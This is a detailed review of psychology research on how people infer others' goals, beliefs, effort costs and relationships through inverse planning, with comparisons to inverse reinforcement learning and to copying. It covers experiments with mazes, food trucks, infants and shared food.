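In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007) model an agent that switches goals with probability c. If there are k goals, it moves to each of the others with probability c / (k − 1). Before taking account of a new step, the observer allows for a possible switch, which pulls the probabilities of the goals back towards even odds, so older evidence gradually counts for less. The 2007 paper uses the labels M2 and M3 the other way round from the 2009 article.

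In the example with A and B, let β be 1 and the chance of a switch be one in four. The models then give these probabilities that the agent currently wants A:

| Steps so far | M1 | M2 | H |
|---|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| One towards A | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Two towards A | 98% | 94% | 88% |
| Two towards A, then one that suits both equally | 98% | 72% | 50% |
| Two towards A, then one towards B | 88% | 26% | 12% |

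While the agent heads steadily for one goal, all three models favour that goal, so an experiment could hardly distinguish them. They differ when the latest step is ambiguous, because H ignores the earlier steps, and when the agent reverses, because M1 still counts those steps as evidence. Depending on the layout of the maze, M3 might explain the reversal as a stop near A on the way to B.

### Aliens in a maze

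For Experiment 1, Baker and colleagues told 16 people from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's volunteer pool that they would see videos of intelligent aliens, each moving towards a goal. The alien appeared as a small circle moving through a maze, and it left a trail so that viewers did not have to remember its path. Goal A was in the upper right corner, B in the lower right, and C in one of four places. A wall rose from the bottom edge, and in some mazes it had a gap the alien could pass through.

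Each of the 99 animations stopped before the alien reached its goal. Participants picked the most likely goal and rated the others against it on a nine-point scale, from "equally likely" to "extremely unlikely". Baker and colleagues rescaled each person's ratings to add up to 1, then averaged them across people.

One comparison gives particularly good evidence that people reason about plans. In two sets of animations, the alien made identical movements, going around the top of the wall and then turning down towards B. When the wall was solid, participants thought A and B about equally likely until the alien turned. When the wall had a gap, they thought B much less likely while the alien was going around, since an alien that wanted B could have gone through the gap. A rule based on the movements alone would give the same answer in both cases, so participants must have considered a route that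 the alien could have used but didn't.

In Experiment 2, 16 other people judged goals with hindsight. They saw a longer path, then a mark at an earlier point on it, and rated which goal the alien "had in mind" at that point. Baker and colleagues scored each model by the correlation between its predictions and the average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. They used cross-validation, setting each model's parameters on some of the data and scoring it on the rest, so that M2 and M3 would not gain an unfair advantage from their extra parameter.

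| Model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|:-:|:-:|
| M1, one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| M2, changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| M3, subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| H, latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

M1 and M3 did badly in Experiment 2 because they assume that the alien had the same final goal all along. Given the whole path, they infer the same goal at every point on it, but people's answers varied from point to point. The subgoal model scored 0.78 on this task in the 2007 analysis, so its score depends a good deal on the details of the analysis, but 0.78 is still far below the score of the model that allows goals to change.

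Experiment 2 may also have encouraged people to think of goals as changing by asking about an earlier moment, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. The instructions added that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go", which may have made the aliens seem less reliable.

### When the latest step is not enough

In Experiment 1, H scores 0.96 and M2 scores 0.97. The difference is statistically significant, but a sceptic could reasonably ask why anyone should credit people with inverse planning when the rule "it wants whatever it just moved towards" does almost as well.

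The models make similar predictions for most of the 99 animations, as in the first rows of the example with A and B, so the overall figures obscure their differences. Baker and colleagues had designed some of the paths to produce different predictions, and they analysed those trials separately. All the mazes in this analysis had a gap in the wall, and at the tenth step the alien's latest movement was equally consistent with either goal. Participants who had seen it go around the wall instead of through the gap rated A nearly twice as likely as B. M1, M2 and M3 also assigned A a higher probability, while H assigned the two goals almost equal probabilities.

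At the next step, some aliens made another ambiguous move. Participants still favoured A, and again H did not. Other aliens turned clearly towards B, and participants switched to B at once. M2 and H also switched, M3 switched only weakly, and M1 still favoured A. Only M2 matched people in all these cases, and all of H's large errors in the experiment came from these trials.

This answers the sceptic on one point, since people do use the earlier part of a path when the latest step is ambiguous, but it doesn't show that they always use it. Someone who normally relied on the latest step, and thought back only when it was ambiguous, would give much the same ratings with less effort.

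Baker and colleagues built H from M2 by letting the goal change freely after every step, so H still needs a planner to work out which goal the latest step favours. Comparing H with M2 therefore tests whether people remember the earlier path, but not whether they could infer goals without a planner. The animations with and without a gap are better evidence on that question.

In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) tested rules that contain no planner. Their own model, GenEA, gives the agent a body and simulates gravity, whereas earlier models mostly treated the agent as a point on a grid. Sixty people saw an agent's first action on a set of blocks and judged which of two arrangements it was trying to build. In other trials, they saw the blocks before and after and judged which of two first actions the agent had taken.

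GenEA's answers correlated with people's at 0.88, significantly better than rules that measured how far the blocks were from their final positions. It also did better than ChatGPT 5.0, since superseded, and a planner without gravity. The last comparison is the most informative. The planner failed where a sensible plan was to pull out one block and let the others fall into place, which suggests that people consider what an action would physically do. The failure of a few simple rules is weaker evidence, because a better rule might exist.

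### Detours that repeat

A detour is more likely to be deliberate if it is repeated. A commuter who once strays a block from the direct route home may have been daydreaming, but one who goes to the same corner every evening probably has a reason to go there. An observer who explained every small deviation by a subgoal could fit any path perfectly but would predict the next one badly.

The 2005 paper tested how people strike this balance. Sixteen observers watched a cartoon mouse run to a piece of cheese from four different starting places in a box with one internal wall. Baker and colleagues told them that the mouse had learned a more or less direct route. In one condition the mouse ran directly to the cheese, and in the other it went first to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box. Its route from the first starting place was the same in both conditions. After each run, observers rated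 which of two routes the mouse would take from a new starting place.

People who saw only direct runs always expected the direct route. Those who saw the detours also expected it at first, then grew more confident in the detour with each run. Bayes' rule explains the gradual change. A hidden subgoal starts out unlikely, partly because it could be anywhere, but each detour is more probable if the subgoal exists. Suppose the odds against a subgoal at that spot are 150 to 1, and each detour is 10 times as probable if the mouse wants to go there. The probability of the subgoal is then 6 per cent after one detour, 40 after two, 87 after three and 99 after four.

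The direct runs also passed through the unmarked spot, so the goal "get the cheese by way of that spot" fitted them too. People ignored this possibility, as the model predicts, because the simpler goal explained the runs equally well. The model's close fit to the ratings is less impressive than this pattern, because Baker and colleagues had only eight average ratings to match and adjusted two parameters just to convert the model's output to the rating scale.

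The same model could explain why the control group in the 1995 infant study looked equally long at a jump and a straight path. In the simulation, the unnecessary jumps the infants had already seen suggest that the circle's goal includes taking that curved route, so another jump is about as likely as a straight path. The simulation matched only the direction of the infants' responses, since looking times are too coarse for a closer comparison.

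Experiment 3 in the 2009 article applied the mouse design more thoroughly. Twenty-three people watched aliens travel to a single marked goal, then predicted which of two routes each alien would take from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues varied whether the paths were direct, whether there was a wall, and how far out of the way the possible subgoal was. Four trials in each of eight conditions gave them 32 average ratings to compare with the models.

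People inferred a subgoal when aliens repeatedly took detours through the same square. The inference was stronger when the detour was longer, or when the aliens reached that square from both sides of a wall. When the aliens took the shortest way over the wall, their paths also shared a square, but people did not infer a subgoal because the wall already explained the overlap.

M3's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.96. M1's correlation was −0.03 because it always predicted the direct route. M2 and H both had correlations of 0.54 because they counted each detour as a change of goal and so predicted more such changes. The comparison was uneven, however, because M2 and H do not naturally carry a goal over from one path to the next, and Baker and colleagues had to extend them to make any prediction.

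### One theory or several?

M2 fits the first two experiments best, and M3 fits the third best. A sceptic may say that inverse planning is bound to fit if its account of goals can change from one experiment to the next.

Baker and colleagues reply that people choose the kind of goal that best explains the behaviour they see. To support this, they calculated how probable the aliens' paths were under each model, without using human ratings. The paths in Experiments 1 and 2 were most probable under M2, and the paths in Experiment 3 were most probable under M3. In Experiment 1, the paths were about 16,000 times as probable under M2 as under M3. An ideal observer would therefore have chosen the same kinds of goal that people seem to have chosen.

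This reply is good, but it holds only for the winning models. H gave the paths in Experiment 1 a lower probability than any other model did, yet it came second in matching people's judgements. The calculation also used all the paths in an experiment at once, whereas participants had to form a view of the aliens as they went along.

The parameter β raises a similar doubt. The value that best fitted people's ratings was 2 for M2 in Experiment 1, 0.5 for M2 in Experiment 2 and 5 for M3 in Experiment 3. Perhaps people thought some aliens were ten times as reliable as others, and Baker and colleagues point out that the paths in Experiment 3 were less erratic. But a low β also makes a model's predictions less extreme, so it would also fit participants who were merely reluctant to use the ends of the scale. The ratings alone cannot distinguish these two explanations.

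*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) identifies a related limitation, which is that most such models treat an agent's mistakes only as random noise in its actions and do not allow for mistaken plans. The goals in M1, M2 and M3 are also simple and cannot express a desire for, say, either of two things but not both.

### What an average can show about one mind

All the correlations in the 2009 article compare a model's predictions with participants' average ratings. If 14 of 16 participants were certain the alien wanted A and the other two were certain it wanted B, the average rating for A would be 88 per cent. The softmax calculation gives the same figure after one step, but no participant would have held a belief close to it.

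Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) raised this problem in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, a paper about everyday guesses, such as how long a cake takes to bake. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had reported in 2006 that people's guesses closely followed Bayesian inference. Mozer and colleagues suspected that the accuracy came mainly from averaging over many people, and built simple heuristics that individuals might use instead. Their paper is not about goals, but the suspicion applies to any model that researchers test on averages. The maze experiments are somewhat less vulnerable because participants could give graded ratings. Fitting the models to each person separately would settle the matter.

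Average judgements are also noisy, which limits what small differences between models can show. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026) had 200 people judge the goals and relationships of agents in 100 animations, with 20 people rating each one. When the researchers repeatedly split the raters into random halves, the two halves' average judgements about goals correlated at 0.92. A model that scored about 0.92 on those animations would agree with one half of the raters about as well as the other half did. People may have agreed more closely about the mazes, which were simpler, but a gap between 0.96 and 0.97 is still a poor basis for choosing a theory. Trials on which the models make clearly different predictions are much more useful.

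A high correlation also leaves the details of a model uncertain. The 2007 paper lists results for Experiment 1 with β from 0.25 to 4 and the chance of changing goals from 10 to 67 per cent. Across these settings, the changing-goals model's correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.98. Baker and colleagues could therefore be fairly confident that people allow for changes of goal, but much less confident about how often people expect them or how reliable people think agents are.

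The results also do not identify the steps by which a person reaches an answer. Psychologists have long debated whether people understand others through a theory of how minds work or through simulation, imagining what they would do themselves. Inverse planning is compatible with both, because the observer could be inverting either a theory of rational action or their own planning system. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring how observers themselves plan in a maze and testing whether inverting those plans predicts how they interpret others. If someone who habitually took wide turns also expected wide turns from other people, that would favour simulation.

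Response times offer some evidence about the process. Shah and colleagues timed people, without telling them, as they made judgements about blocks. People answered faster when GenEA favoured one option more strongly, with correlations of −0.54 and −0.59 in two experiments. GenEA predicted these times better than people's own ratings did, so it captured more than their final confidence. But Shah and colleagues claim only to have identified the problem that people solve, and think the mind might approximate the solution with a collection of smaller models.

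If people run a planner in reverse, they probably have to approximate, because exact inverse planning soon takes too much computation. Blokpoel, in *How action understanding can be rational, Bayesian and tractable*, asks whether the computations would be feasible in situations of everyday complexity, since Bayesian inference is generally intractable without constraints. According to *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), the computation needed for exact inference grows in proportion to the number of possible goals, the amount of planning at each step and the number of steps. Three goals are manageable, but if an agent in the maze may also visit any one of 153 squares on the way, there are about 460 possibilities. With two such visits, counting different orders separately, there are about 70,000.

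People may simplify the inference when there is too much to consider. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* argues that human judgements depart from perfect inverse planning when many different plans lead to the same goal, and proposes that people are biased towards plans that are easy to predict. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* suggests that cues in the situation bring a few candidate goals to mind, and that the observer runs the planner in reverse only for those. Such an observer could handle an unlimited range of goals with a reasonable amount of computation, but would misread an agent whose real goal was not among those candidates.

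## Adding beliefs, effort and relationships to the model

In the maze experiments, the modellers assumed that every alien knew the whole maze, but people often act on false beliefs. Suppose someone in the nine-square room wants their keys, which are by the door, but thinks they left them by the window. They will walk to the window. An observer who assumes that people know where things are will conclude that this person doesn't want the keys.

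Standard IRL makes the same assumption, because the agent in an MDP always knows which state it is in. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) removes this assumption. The agent has a belief, which is a probability for each state the world might be in, and receives observations that depend on the true state. After each observation it updates its belief by Bayes' rule, then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward given that belief. The person looking for keys might start 90 per cent sure that the keys are by the window. After seeing nothing there, they become sure that the keys are by the door and turn round.

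### Lunch at the food trucks

In 2017 Baker and colleagues built Bayesian theory of mind, a model of human observers that inverts a POMDP. In their main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

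Observers judged that he liked Mexican food best and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. That truck is not in the scene, so a rule such as "he wants whatever he moves towards" could not identify it as the one he wanted.

An observer has to infer his desire and his belief together. Suppose he values Korean food at 6 and Mexican food at 10, reaching the Korean truck takes no effort, and the effort of walking around the building subtracts 2 each way. Eating at the Korean truck without looking further is worth 6. Going to look is worth 8 if the Mexican truck is there, and 2 if he has to come back. He should therefore walk only if he thinks the chance of finding the Mexican truck is above two in three. If he values Mexican food at 18, a chance above two in seven is enough. An observer who sees only the walk can't tell whether he mildly prefers Mexican food and is confident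 the truck is there, or strongly prefers it and doubts the truck is there.

Baker and colleagues' model gives a probability to each combination. For a single action, the calculation is:

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

A percept is what the student sees, which the model takes to be everything in his line of sight. The right-hand side, read from right to left, starts with the observer's prior over what the student believes and wants and where the trucks are. The observer then works out what the student would see, how that would change his belief, and how likely he would be to act as he did. The last step uses softmax choice, as before.

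Sixteen people watched the student in 73 scenarios with different layouts, trucks and paths. They rated how much he liked each truck and what he had first believed was in the far spot. Baker and colleagues compared their model with three simpler ones, using correlations with the average ratings:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|:-:|:-:|
| Bayesian theory of mind | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| TrueBelief, in which the agent knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
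| NoCost, in which walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| MotionHeuristic, which converts movements directly into ratings | 0.62 | 0.77 |

TrueBelief is the closest of these to standard IRL. It was bound to fail on beliefs, but it also did worse on desires, because it could not explain well why someone would go to a truck that wasn't there. An observer who ignores beliefs can therefore misjudge what people want.

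The evidence about beliefs is weaker. MotionHeuristic, with ten weights fitted to people's belief ratings, predicted those ratings about as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues point out that its predictions mostly fell into two clusters, so it captured little beyond whether a rating would be high or low. The criticism is fair, but this experiment alone gives little reason to prefer their account of how people infer beliefs.

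The figure of 0.91 for desires mainly reflects how well the model predicted differences between seven broad types among the 73 scenarios, such as going straight to the near truck or returning to it after a look behind the building. Within each type, people's desire ratings hardly varied, and the model's predictions had almost no relationship to them. Baker and colleagues had also excluded five scenarios in which no rational agent would have taken the path shown, so the results don't indicate how people interpret behaviour that makes no sense.

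Their second experiment distinguished the models better. Participants saw the agent's path but not the food carts, and had to work out where each cart was. They knew that the agent liked Afghani food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. In one trial, the agent looked at the north spot, went on to the west spot, then returned north to eat. People concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghani cart in the west. The agent must have passed up the Burmese cart in the hope of something better, then found the Afghani cart closed. If he had found the Colombian cart in the west, he would have gone on to check the east.

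Across 19 such paths, the full model's correlation with the average judgements of 176 people was 0.91. The correlation was 0.63 for TrueBelief, 0.46 for NoCost and 0.61 for MotionHeuristic, even though MotionHeuristic had 48 fitted weights. A model that included the agent's beliefs fitted participants' answers best, although participants never had to mention those beliefs.

Only part of this is IRL. Russell's 1998 definition includes measurements of what the agent sensed among the observer's data, so inferring how much the student values each truck from his path and line of sight counts as IRL. Inferring his initial belief doesn't, because a belief isn't a reward. In the second experiment, the observer already knows the agent's preferences and infers the state of the world, so that isn't IRL either. Bayesian theory of mind is better described as a model of the agent that supports several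 inferences, one of which is IRL.

The model has no separate goal of finding something out. In the model, the student goes behind the building because that might lead to a better lunch, whereas people might also say that he went to see which truck was there. The model also requires a complete description of what he might believe, which is manageable with two parking spots but much harder in everyday life.

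### The same choice by a strong and a weak person

Every step in the food-truck model has the same small cost, whoever takes it. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, argue that observers also allow for differences between people in how costly an action is. They propose that people, from infancy, expect others to maximise utility, which they define as reward minus cost:

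U(plan) = R(outcome) − C(actions)

An agent chooses the plan with the highest utility, with some noise, and does nothing if every plan's cost exceeds its reward. The observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the rewards and costs together.

Suppose a strong person and a weak person each come across a heavy box of free records. Carrying it home would cost the strong person 2 and the weak person 8. If both choose sensibly, an observer can draw these conclusions about how much each of them values the records:

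| | Strong person | Weak person |
|---|:-:|:-:|
| Carries the box home | More than 2 | More than 8 |
| Leaves it behind | Less than 2 | Less than 8 |

If both take the box, the weak person's choice is better evidence of loving records. If both leave it, the strong person's choice is better evidence of indifference, because the weak person might have wanted the records badly and still left them.

Young children seem to reason this way. In one of Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' experiments, five-year-olds saw a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally close, and cookies when the cookies were closer. The puppet had chosen each treat once, but the children thought it preferred crackers. In another experiment, children learned that one puppet preferred crackers to cookies and a second liked them equally. Both puppets then took cookies from a low box instead of crackers from a high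 one. When asked which puppet could not climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

The experiment most like the example with the records involved two-year-olds, who saw one puppet make a toy play music at the first attempt and another take several. At first, the children judged the competent puppet nicer. Both puppets then refused to help a parent work the toy. After that, the children still preferred to play with the competent puppet but judged the other one nicer, apparently because it would have needed more effort to help.

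Adults can also infer costs and rewards together. In one task, an agent crosses two kinds of terrain and may collect packages on the way. Observers judge how hard each terrain is to cross and how much the agent values each package. A conference paper with the same main title, *The naïve utility calculus*, reports that a model inferring both costs and rewards fits such judgements better than one that infers only goals.

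Separating effort from reward is the addition closest to IRL. An MDP can already represent effort as negative reward, which is why the moves in the nine-square room had a reward of −1. The separation lets an observer reuse each part in new situations. If someone struggles with heavy boxes but loves records, the observer can predict that they will also struggle with a box of books and will still love records that are easy to carry. A single total for "carrying this box home" would not support either prediction.

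The split also introduces an ambiguity, since a person who walks a long way to a café may love the coffee or enjoy walking. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people assume by default that others dislike the effort of acting and value the outcome, and consider other explanations only when that assumption fails.

### Infants and effort

The 1995 study of jumping circles did not show whether infants have any notion of cost or just expect a straight path when nothing is in the way. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, tested this by keeping an obstacle in place. Twenty infants watched a red ball with a face jump just high enough to clear tall barriers of various heights. A much lower barrier then appeared, and the ball made either a small jump or a familiar high one. The infants looked at the high jump for 16.2 seconds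 on average and at the small one for 11.4. A preference for straight paths cannot explain the difference, since neither path was straight.

A second group of 20 saw the same movements with the barriers beyond the goal, where they blocked nothing, and looked about equally long at both jumps. A third group saw the ball jump for no reason, and then saw a barrier block its way for the first time. They looked longer at the high jump (12.5 seconds against 10.2), so infants do not need to see an agent behave efficiently before they expect it to.

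The contrast between the first two groups, which shows that infants don't simply prefer high jumps, is rather fragile. It was no longer statistically significant after Liu and Spelke removed one infant with an unusually large influence on the result. The main finding has more support. Chuey, Asaba and colleagues (2021), in *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, repeated the first experiment over video calls with 27 infants, who looked at the high jump for 19.7 seconds and the small one for 14.1. These infants were 6 to 13 months old, averaging over 10 months, so the replication provides less evidence about six-month-olds. *Better Together* reports a similar result at 14 months, when infants looked longer if an agent chose the less efficient of two ways to reach the same goal.

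These experiments concern cost alone. To infer from someone's effort what they want, an infant must also connect cost with reward. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tested this with 80 infants in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*. An animated agent jumped a low barrier to reach one character but refused to jump a medium one. For a second character, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. It therefore approached and refused each character once. Both characters then appeared with nothing in the way, and the agent went to one of them. Two further experiments replaced the barriers with ramps and with gaps in the ground.

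| Obstacle | Infants | Looking time when the agent chose the character it had done less for | Looking time when it chose the character it had done more for |
|---|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

In each experiment, the infants looked longer when the agent chose the character it had made less effort to reach, as if they had expected the opposite. Liu and colleagues had predicted the direction of this result in the second and third experiments, but not in the first.

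Using three kinds of obstacle helps rule out simpler cues. A higher barrier requires a longer and faster jump, but distance and speed were the same on all the ramps, and jump height was the same over all the gaps. An infant who judged by only one of these cues would fail at least one experiment. *Nature and origins of intuitive psychology in human infants* (Liu, 2020) reports that models that measured effort by path length, measured reward by how often the agent chose a goal, or kept effort and reward separate each failed to explain some of these findings or earlier ones.

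A less demanding explanation is also possible, because the agent accepted the medium obstacle for one character and refused it for the other. An infant who remembered only those two events could predict the final choice without comparing low effort with medium effort. The infant would still have to notice the size of the obstacle and connect a refusal with a weaker preference, but would not need a general rule that more effort means more value. The results also show only which character infants expected the agent to prefer, not how strong they thought the preference was.

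It is also unclear what infants count as a cost. Liu and colleagues suggest that it could be a sense of exertion, an intuitive idea of physical force, or both. In their later experiments, one-year-olds expected an agent to avoid dangerous jumps, which suggests that effort need not be the only cost.

Infants are unlikely to have learned about these costs by leaping over barriers themselves. Liu describes experiments with three-month-olds, who could not yet reach for objects. They looked longer at a needlessly roundabout reach than at a direct one when the hand lit up an object by touching it. When the hand stopped short and the object lit up half a second later, they looked equally long at both. They seem to have expected efficiency only when they could see what the action achieved.

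The experiments on effort and value are the most important for the comparison with IRL. The infants saw what an agent did when its actions took different amounts of effort and apparently inferred what it wanted, which is an IRL problem with two candidate answers. The results can be explained without assuming that the infants attributed beliefs to the agent, who could see everything it needed to.

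### Wanting someone else to succeed

Toddlers also appear to consider effort when they judge helpers. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* reports this preference but leaves open whether the toddlers responded to the difficulty itself. They may instead have inferred that anyone attempting a harder climb must want more strongly to reach the top.

In either case, a helper's goal depends on someone else's. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, express this by putting one agent's reward inside another's:

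Reward to the helper = ρ × (expected reward to the other agent) − cost of the helper's action

The number ρ measures how much the first agent cares about the second, and is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. Suppose pushing the other agent onto a flower would increase that agent's reward by 1 and reduce the helper's own reward by 1. A helper with ρ = 2 will push, because it values the other agent's gain at 2, but a helper with ρ = 0.5 will not. To work out which actions would help, the helper also needs a model of how the other agent plans.

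Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults animations of a large and a small agent in a maze with a flower and a tree. The large agent could push the small one, and in half of the 24 scenarios it could also push a boulder. Participants judged at four points in each scenario whether the large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or was helping or hindering the small one. The rival model used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents, with weights fitted to people's judgements.

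Inverse planning did only slightly better than the cue model overall, with a correlation of 0.83 against 0.77. The cue model did better for the flower and the tree, scoring 0.85 and 0.90 against 0.79 and 0.77. Inverse planning did better on social goals, scoring 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering, against 0.67 and 0.66. The cue model often could not distinguish helping from hindering. Pushing someone, moving a boulder and stepping aside look quite different, but all three can help. The cue model also transferred badly, with a correlation of 0.42 on the scenarios with a boulder when its weights were fitted to those without one.

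The model's inferences did not always match people's judgments. In one scenario, the small agent was about to enter the room with the flower when the large one pushed it a step forward from behind. People took this as strong evidence of helping. Under the model it was not, because the small agent would have got there anyway and the push took effort. Ullman and colleagues add that people often help even when the goal probably won't be reached, which their model can't explain either. Perhaps people judge helping by the gesture as well as by its effect.

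This is still IRL, because the observer is inferring a reward function, but the large agent's reward depends on what the small agent wants. A fixed reward for getting the small agent to the flower could explain one animation. If the small agent then decided it wanted the tree instead, that reward would predict more pushing towards the flower, whereas a helper would start pushing towards the tree. The observer is therefore using IRL to interpret an agent that has its own theory of mind and acts on what it thinks the other agent wants.

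### Sharing a burrito

A helper's reward depends on another person, and costs can too. Two close friends may happily bite from the same burrito, while two colleagues would probably look for a knife. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, add this difference to the cost of an action:

Cost = effort + risk × (1 − I)^γ

The second term is the discomfort of the action. Risk measures how much the action exposes people to each other, for example through saliva, touch or private information. I is the intimacy of the relationship, from 0 to 1, and γ controls how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises.

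Suppose biting from the same burrito has a risk of 4 and an effort of 0, while fetching a knife has a risk of 0 and an effort of 2. With γ at 1, the penalty for biting is only 0.4 for close friends with an intimacy of 0.9, so they bite. The penalty is 3.6 for colleagues with an intimacy of 0.1, so they fetch the knife. An observer who knows they are colleagues and sees them bite can infer that the knife was probably far away and that they wanted the burrito a good deal. An observer who doesn't know their relationship may infer instead that they are close.

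Chen and colleagues tested the model in six experiments with 1,554 people, who read short stories about pairs of people. The researchers measured how readers' judgements changed after learning what the pair did. In the first two experiments, readers knew the relationship and inferred how much the pair wanted the food. Readers took sharing as stronger evidence of desire when the relationship was formal, and declining to share as stronger evidence of indifference when it was intimate.

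In the next two experiments, readers learned how much the pair wanted the food and judged their relationship. Biting from the same burrito made readers think the pair were closer, but less so if the pair badly wanted the food or a knife was hard to get. The last two experiments extended both kinds of inference to similar situations, such as sharing earbuds, sleeping under one blanket and confiding the details of a breakup.

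The model's predictions correlated with the average changes in judgement at 0.991, 0.987 and 0.988 for the three pairs of experiments. Judgements from different halves of the participants correlated at about 0.997, so there was little room for improvement. Weights estimated from the food stories alone also predicted judgements about the other stories well, with a correlation of 0.977.

Chen and colleagues compared their model with two reduced versions. One had no discomfort term, so it could not infer a relationship at all, and its failure is therefore uninformative. The other treated risky actions as a direct sign of intimacy. It correctly predicted that biting would suggest closeness, but not that hunger or a missing knife would weaken that inference. This second failure is good evidence that people weigh relationships against other explanations instead of inferring them from the action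 alone.

The very high correlations deserve some caution because they compare averages over many stories, which hides errors on single stories, and because the reported results include an adjustment Chen and colleagues made to the model after seeing the data. For each story, a language model listed other things the pair could have done, then scored every action for effort, risk and how well it satisfied the goal. This let the researchers use everyday situations instead of mazes. But the language model supplied the knowledge that sharing earbuds is more intimate than sharing a table, and the experiments do not show how people acquire or retrieve that knowledge.

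Chen and colleagues treat intimacy as part of the environment, like a wall, rather than as a reward or a belief in one person's head. Inferring a friendship from a shared burrito therefore resembles inferring a hidden obstacle from a jump. Readers who know the relationship and infer the desire are doing IRL with a richer account of cost. They can also use the same planner to infer the relationship from a known desire, but that is not IRL, because IRL infers rewards.

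To keep the calculation simple, the model treats each pair as a single planner with one set of desires and one view of the relationship. It therefore cannot represent a person who shares a burrito reluctantly because a colleague has already taken a bite. Representing that person would require two planners with separate desires, as in Ullman and colleagues' maze, and each might also need a belief about how close the other thinks their relationship is.

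## The view that people copy, and experiments that test it

Adding beliefs, effort and relationships to inverse planning helps it match people's judgements, but also gives the observer more to work out. Many researchers doubt that people reason this much when they learn from each other. They think a learner often just does what others do, or comes to favour what others choose, without considering what those people wanted.

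### Why copying may be enough

Suppose a new employee notices that her colleagues always take the stairs to lunch. If she does the same, she avoids a long wait for a crowded lift, even if she never learns that this is their reason. Copying works because she wants what they want and starts from the same floor. To infer their reason, she would have to consider possibilities such as exercise, a broken lift or a shop on the way down, and she would probably still take the stairs.

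Inference can take a lot of computation even in small problems. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette, Pauli and colleagues, 2017) describes an exact model of an observer who watches someone play three slot machines and infers which foods each machine gives out. The observer never sees the prizes, so the model has to consider every sequence of prizes the player might have received. With three foods and 100 plays, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sequences. Collette and colleagues used an approximation instead. People could do the same, but someone who only copies the player doesn't need to make this inference.

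Copying can also preserve steps whose purpose the learner can't see. For example, boiling kidney beans hard before simmering them destroys a toxin. An observer who infers only that the cook wants soft beans may skip the boiling and become ill, while someone who copies every step will avoid this. Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025), in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, report a similar argument from theorists of cultural evolution, who think faithful copying lets children quickly pick up conventions and rituals they could hardly discover alone.

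### Two ways to copy

People who copy still need a rule for combining what others do with what they have learned themselves. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020) compared two such rules. In both, the learner keeps a value Q for each option, raises it after a win and lowers it after a loss, and chooses between options using softmax.

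Under decision biasing, seeing the agent choose option d shifts the learner's policy towards d:

π(d) ← π(d) + α[1 − π(d)]

Under value shaping, the same observation raises the value of d, as if the learner had chosen it and won a point:

Q(d) ← Q(d) + α[1 − Q(d)]

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the learner responds. Decision biasing is closer to behaviour cloning because it changes the learner's policy but not its values.

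Suppose a learner values two symbols equally, at 0, with α at 0.2 and β at 2. Leaving aside what the learner finds out from its own wins and losses, these are its chances of choosing the symbol the agent chose:

| | Decision biasing | Value shaping |
|---|:-:|:-:|
| Before watching | 50% | 50% |
| After one observation | 60% | 60% |
| After two observations in a row | 60% | 67% |
| After two observations, on the learner's second choice | 50% | 67% |

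A single observation followed by a single choice cannot distinguish standard decision biasing from value shaping. The two differ over longer runs because, under standard decision biasing, the learner starts each choice from their own values, unaffected by earlier observations, whereas value shaping changes those values. A learner who uses value shaping comes to like what the agent liked, with no record that the preference came from someone else.

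### Choosing between two symbols

Najar and colleagues tested these rules on 24 people in one experiment and 44 in another. Participants repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols, one of which won a point more often. Between their own choices they saw another player's choices, sometimes several in a row, but never the results of those choices. They thought the player was a fellow participant, but a computer generated the choices. A skilled player picked the better symbol 80 per cent of the time and an unskilled one 20 per cent.

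The comparison also included a learner that used a simple form of IRL. It kept a separate estimate of how much the other player valued each symbol, then used that estimate to bias its own choices.

When the other player was skilled, value shaping fitted best in both experiments, describing an estimated 90 per cent of participants in one and nearly all of them in the other. When the other player was unskilled, the best model ignored that player entirely. Value shaping also fitted best on an existing dataset of 302 people, although it described only about half of them. Simulations gave strong evidence against decision biasing, because they showed the influence of a demonstration fading between the learner's first and second choices, unlike in the human data. The IRL learner reproduced the lasting influence seen in people, so the evidence against it is its somewhat worse fit.

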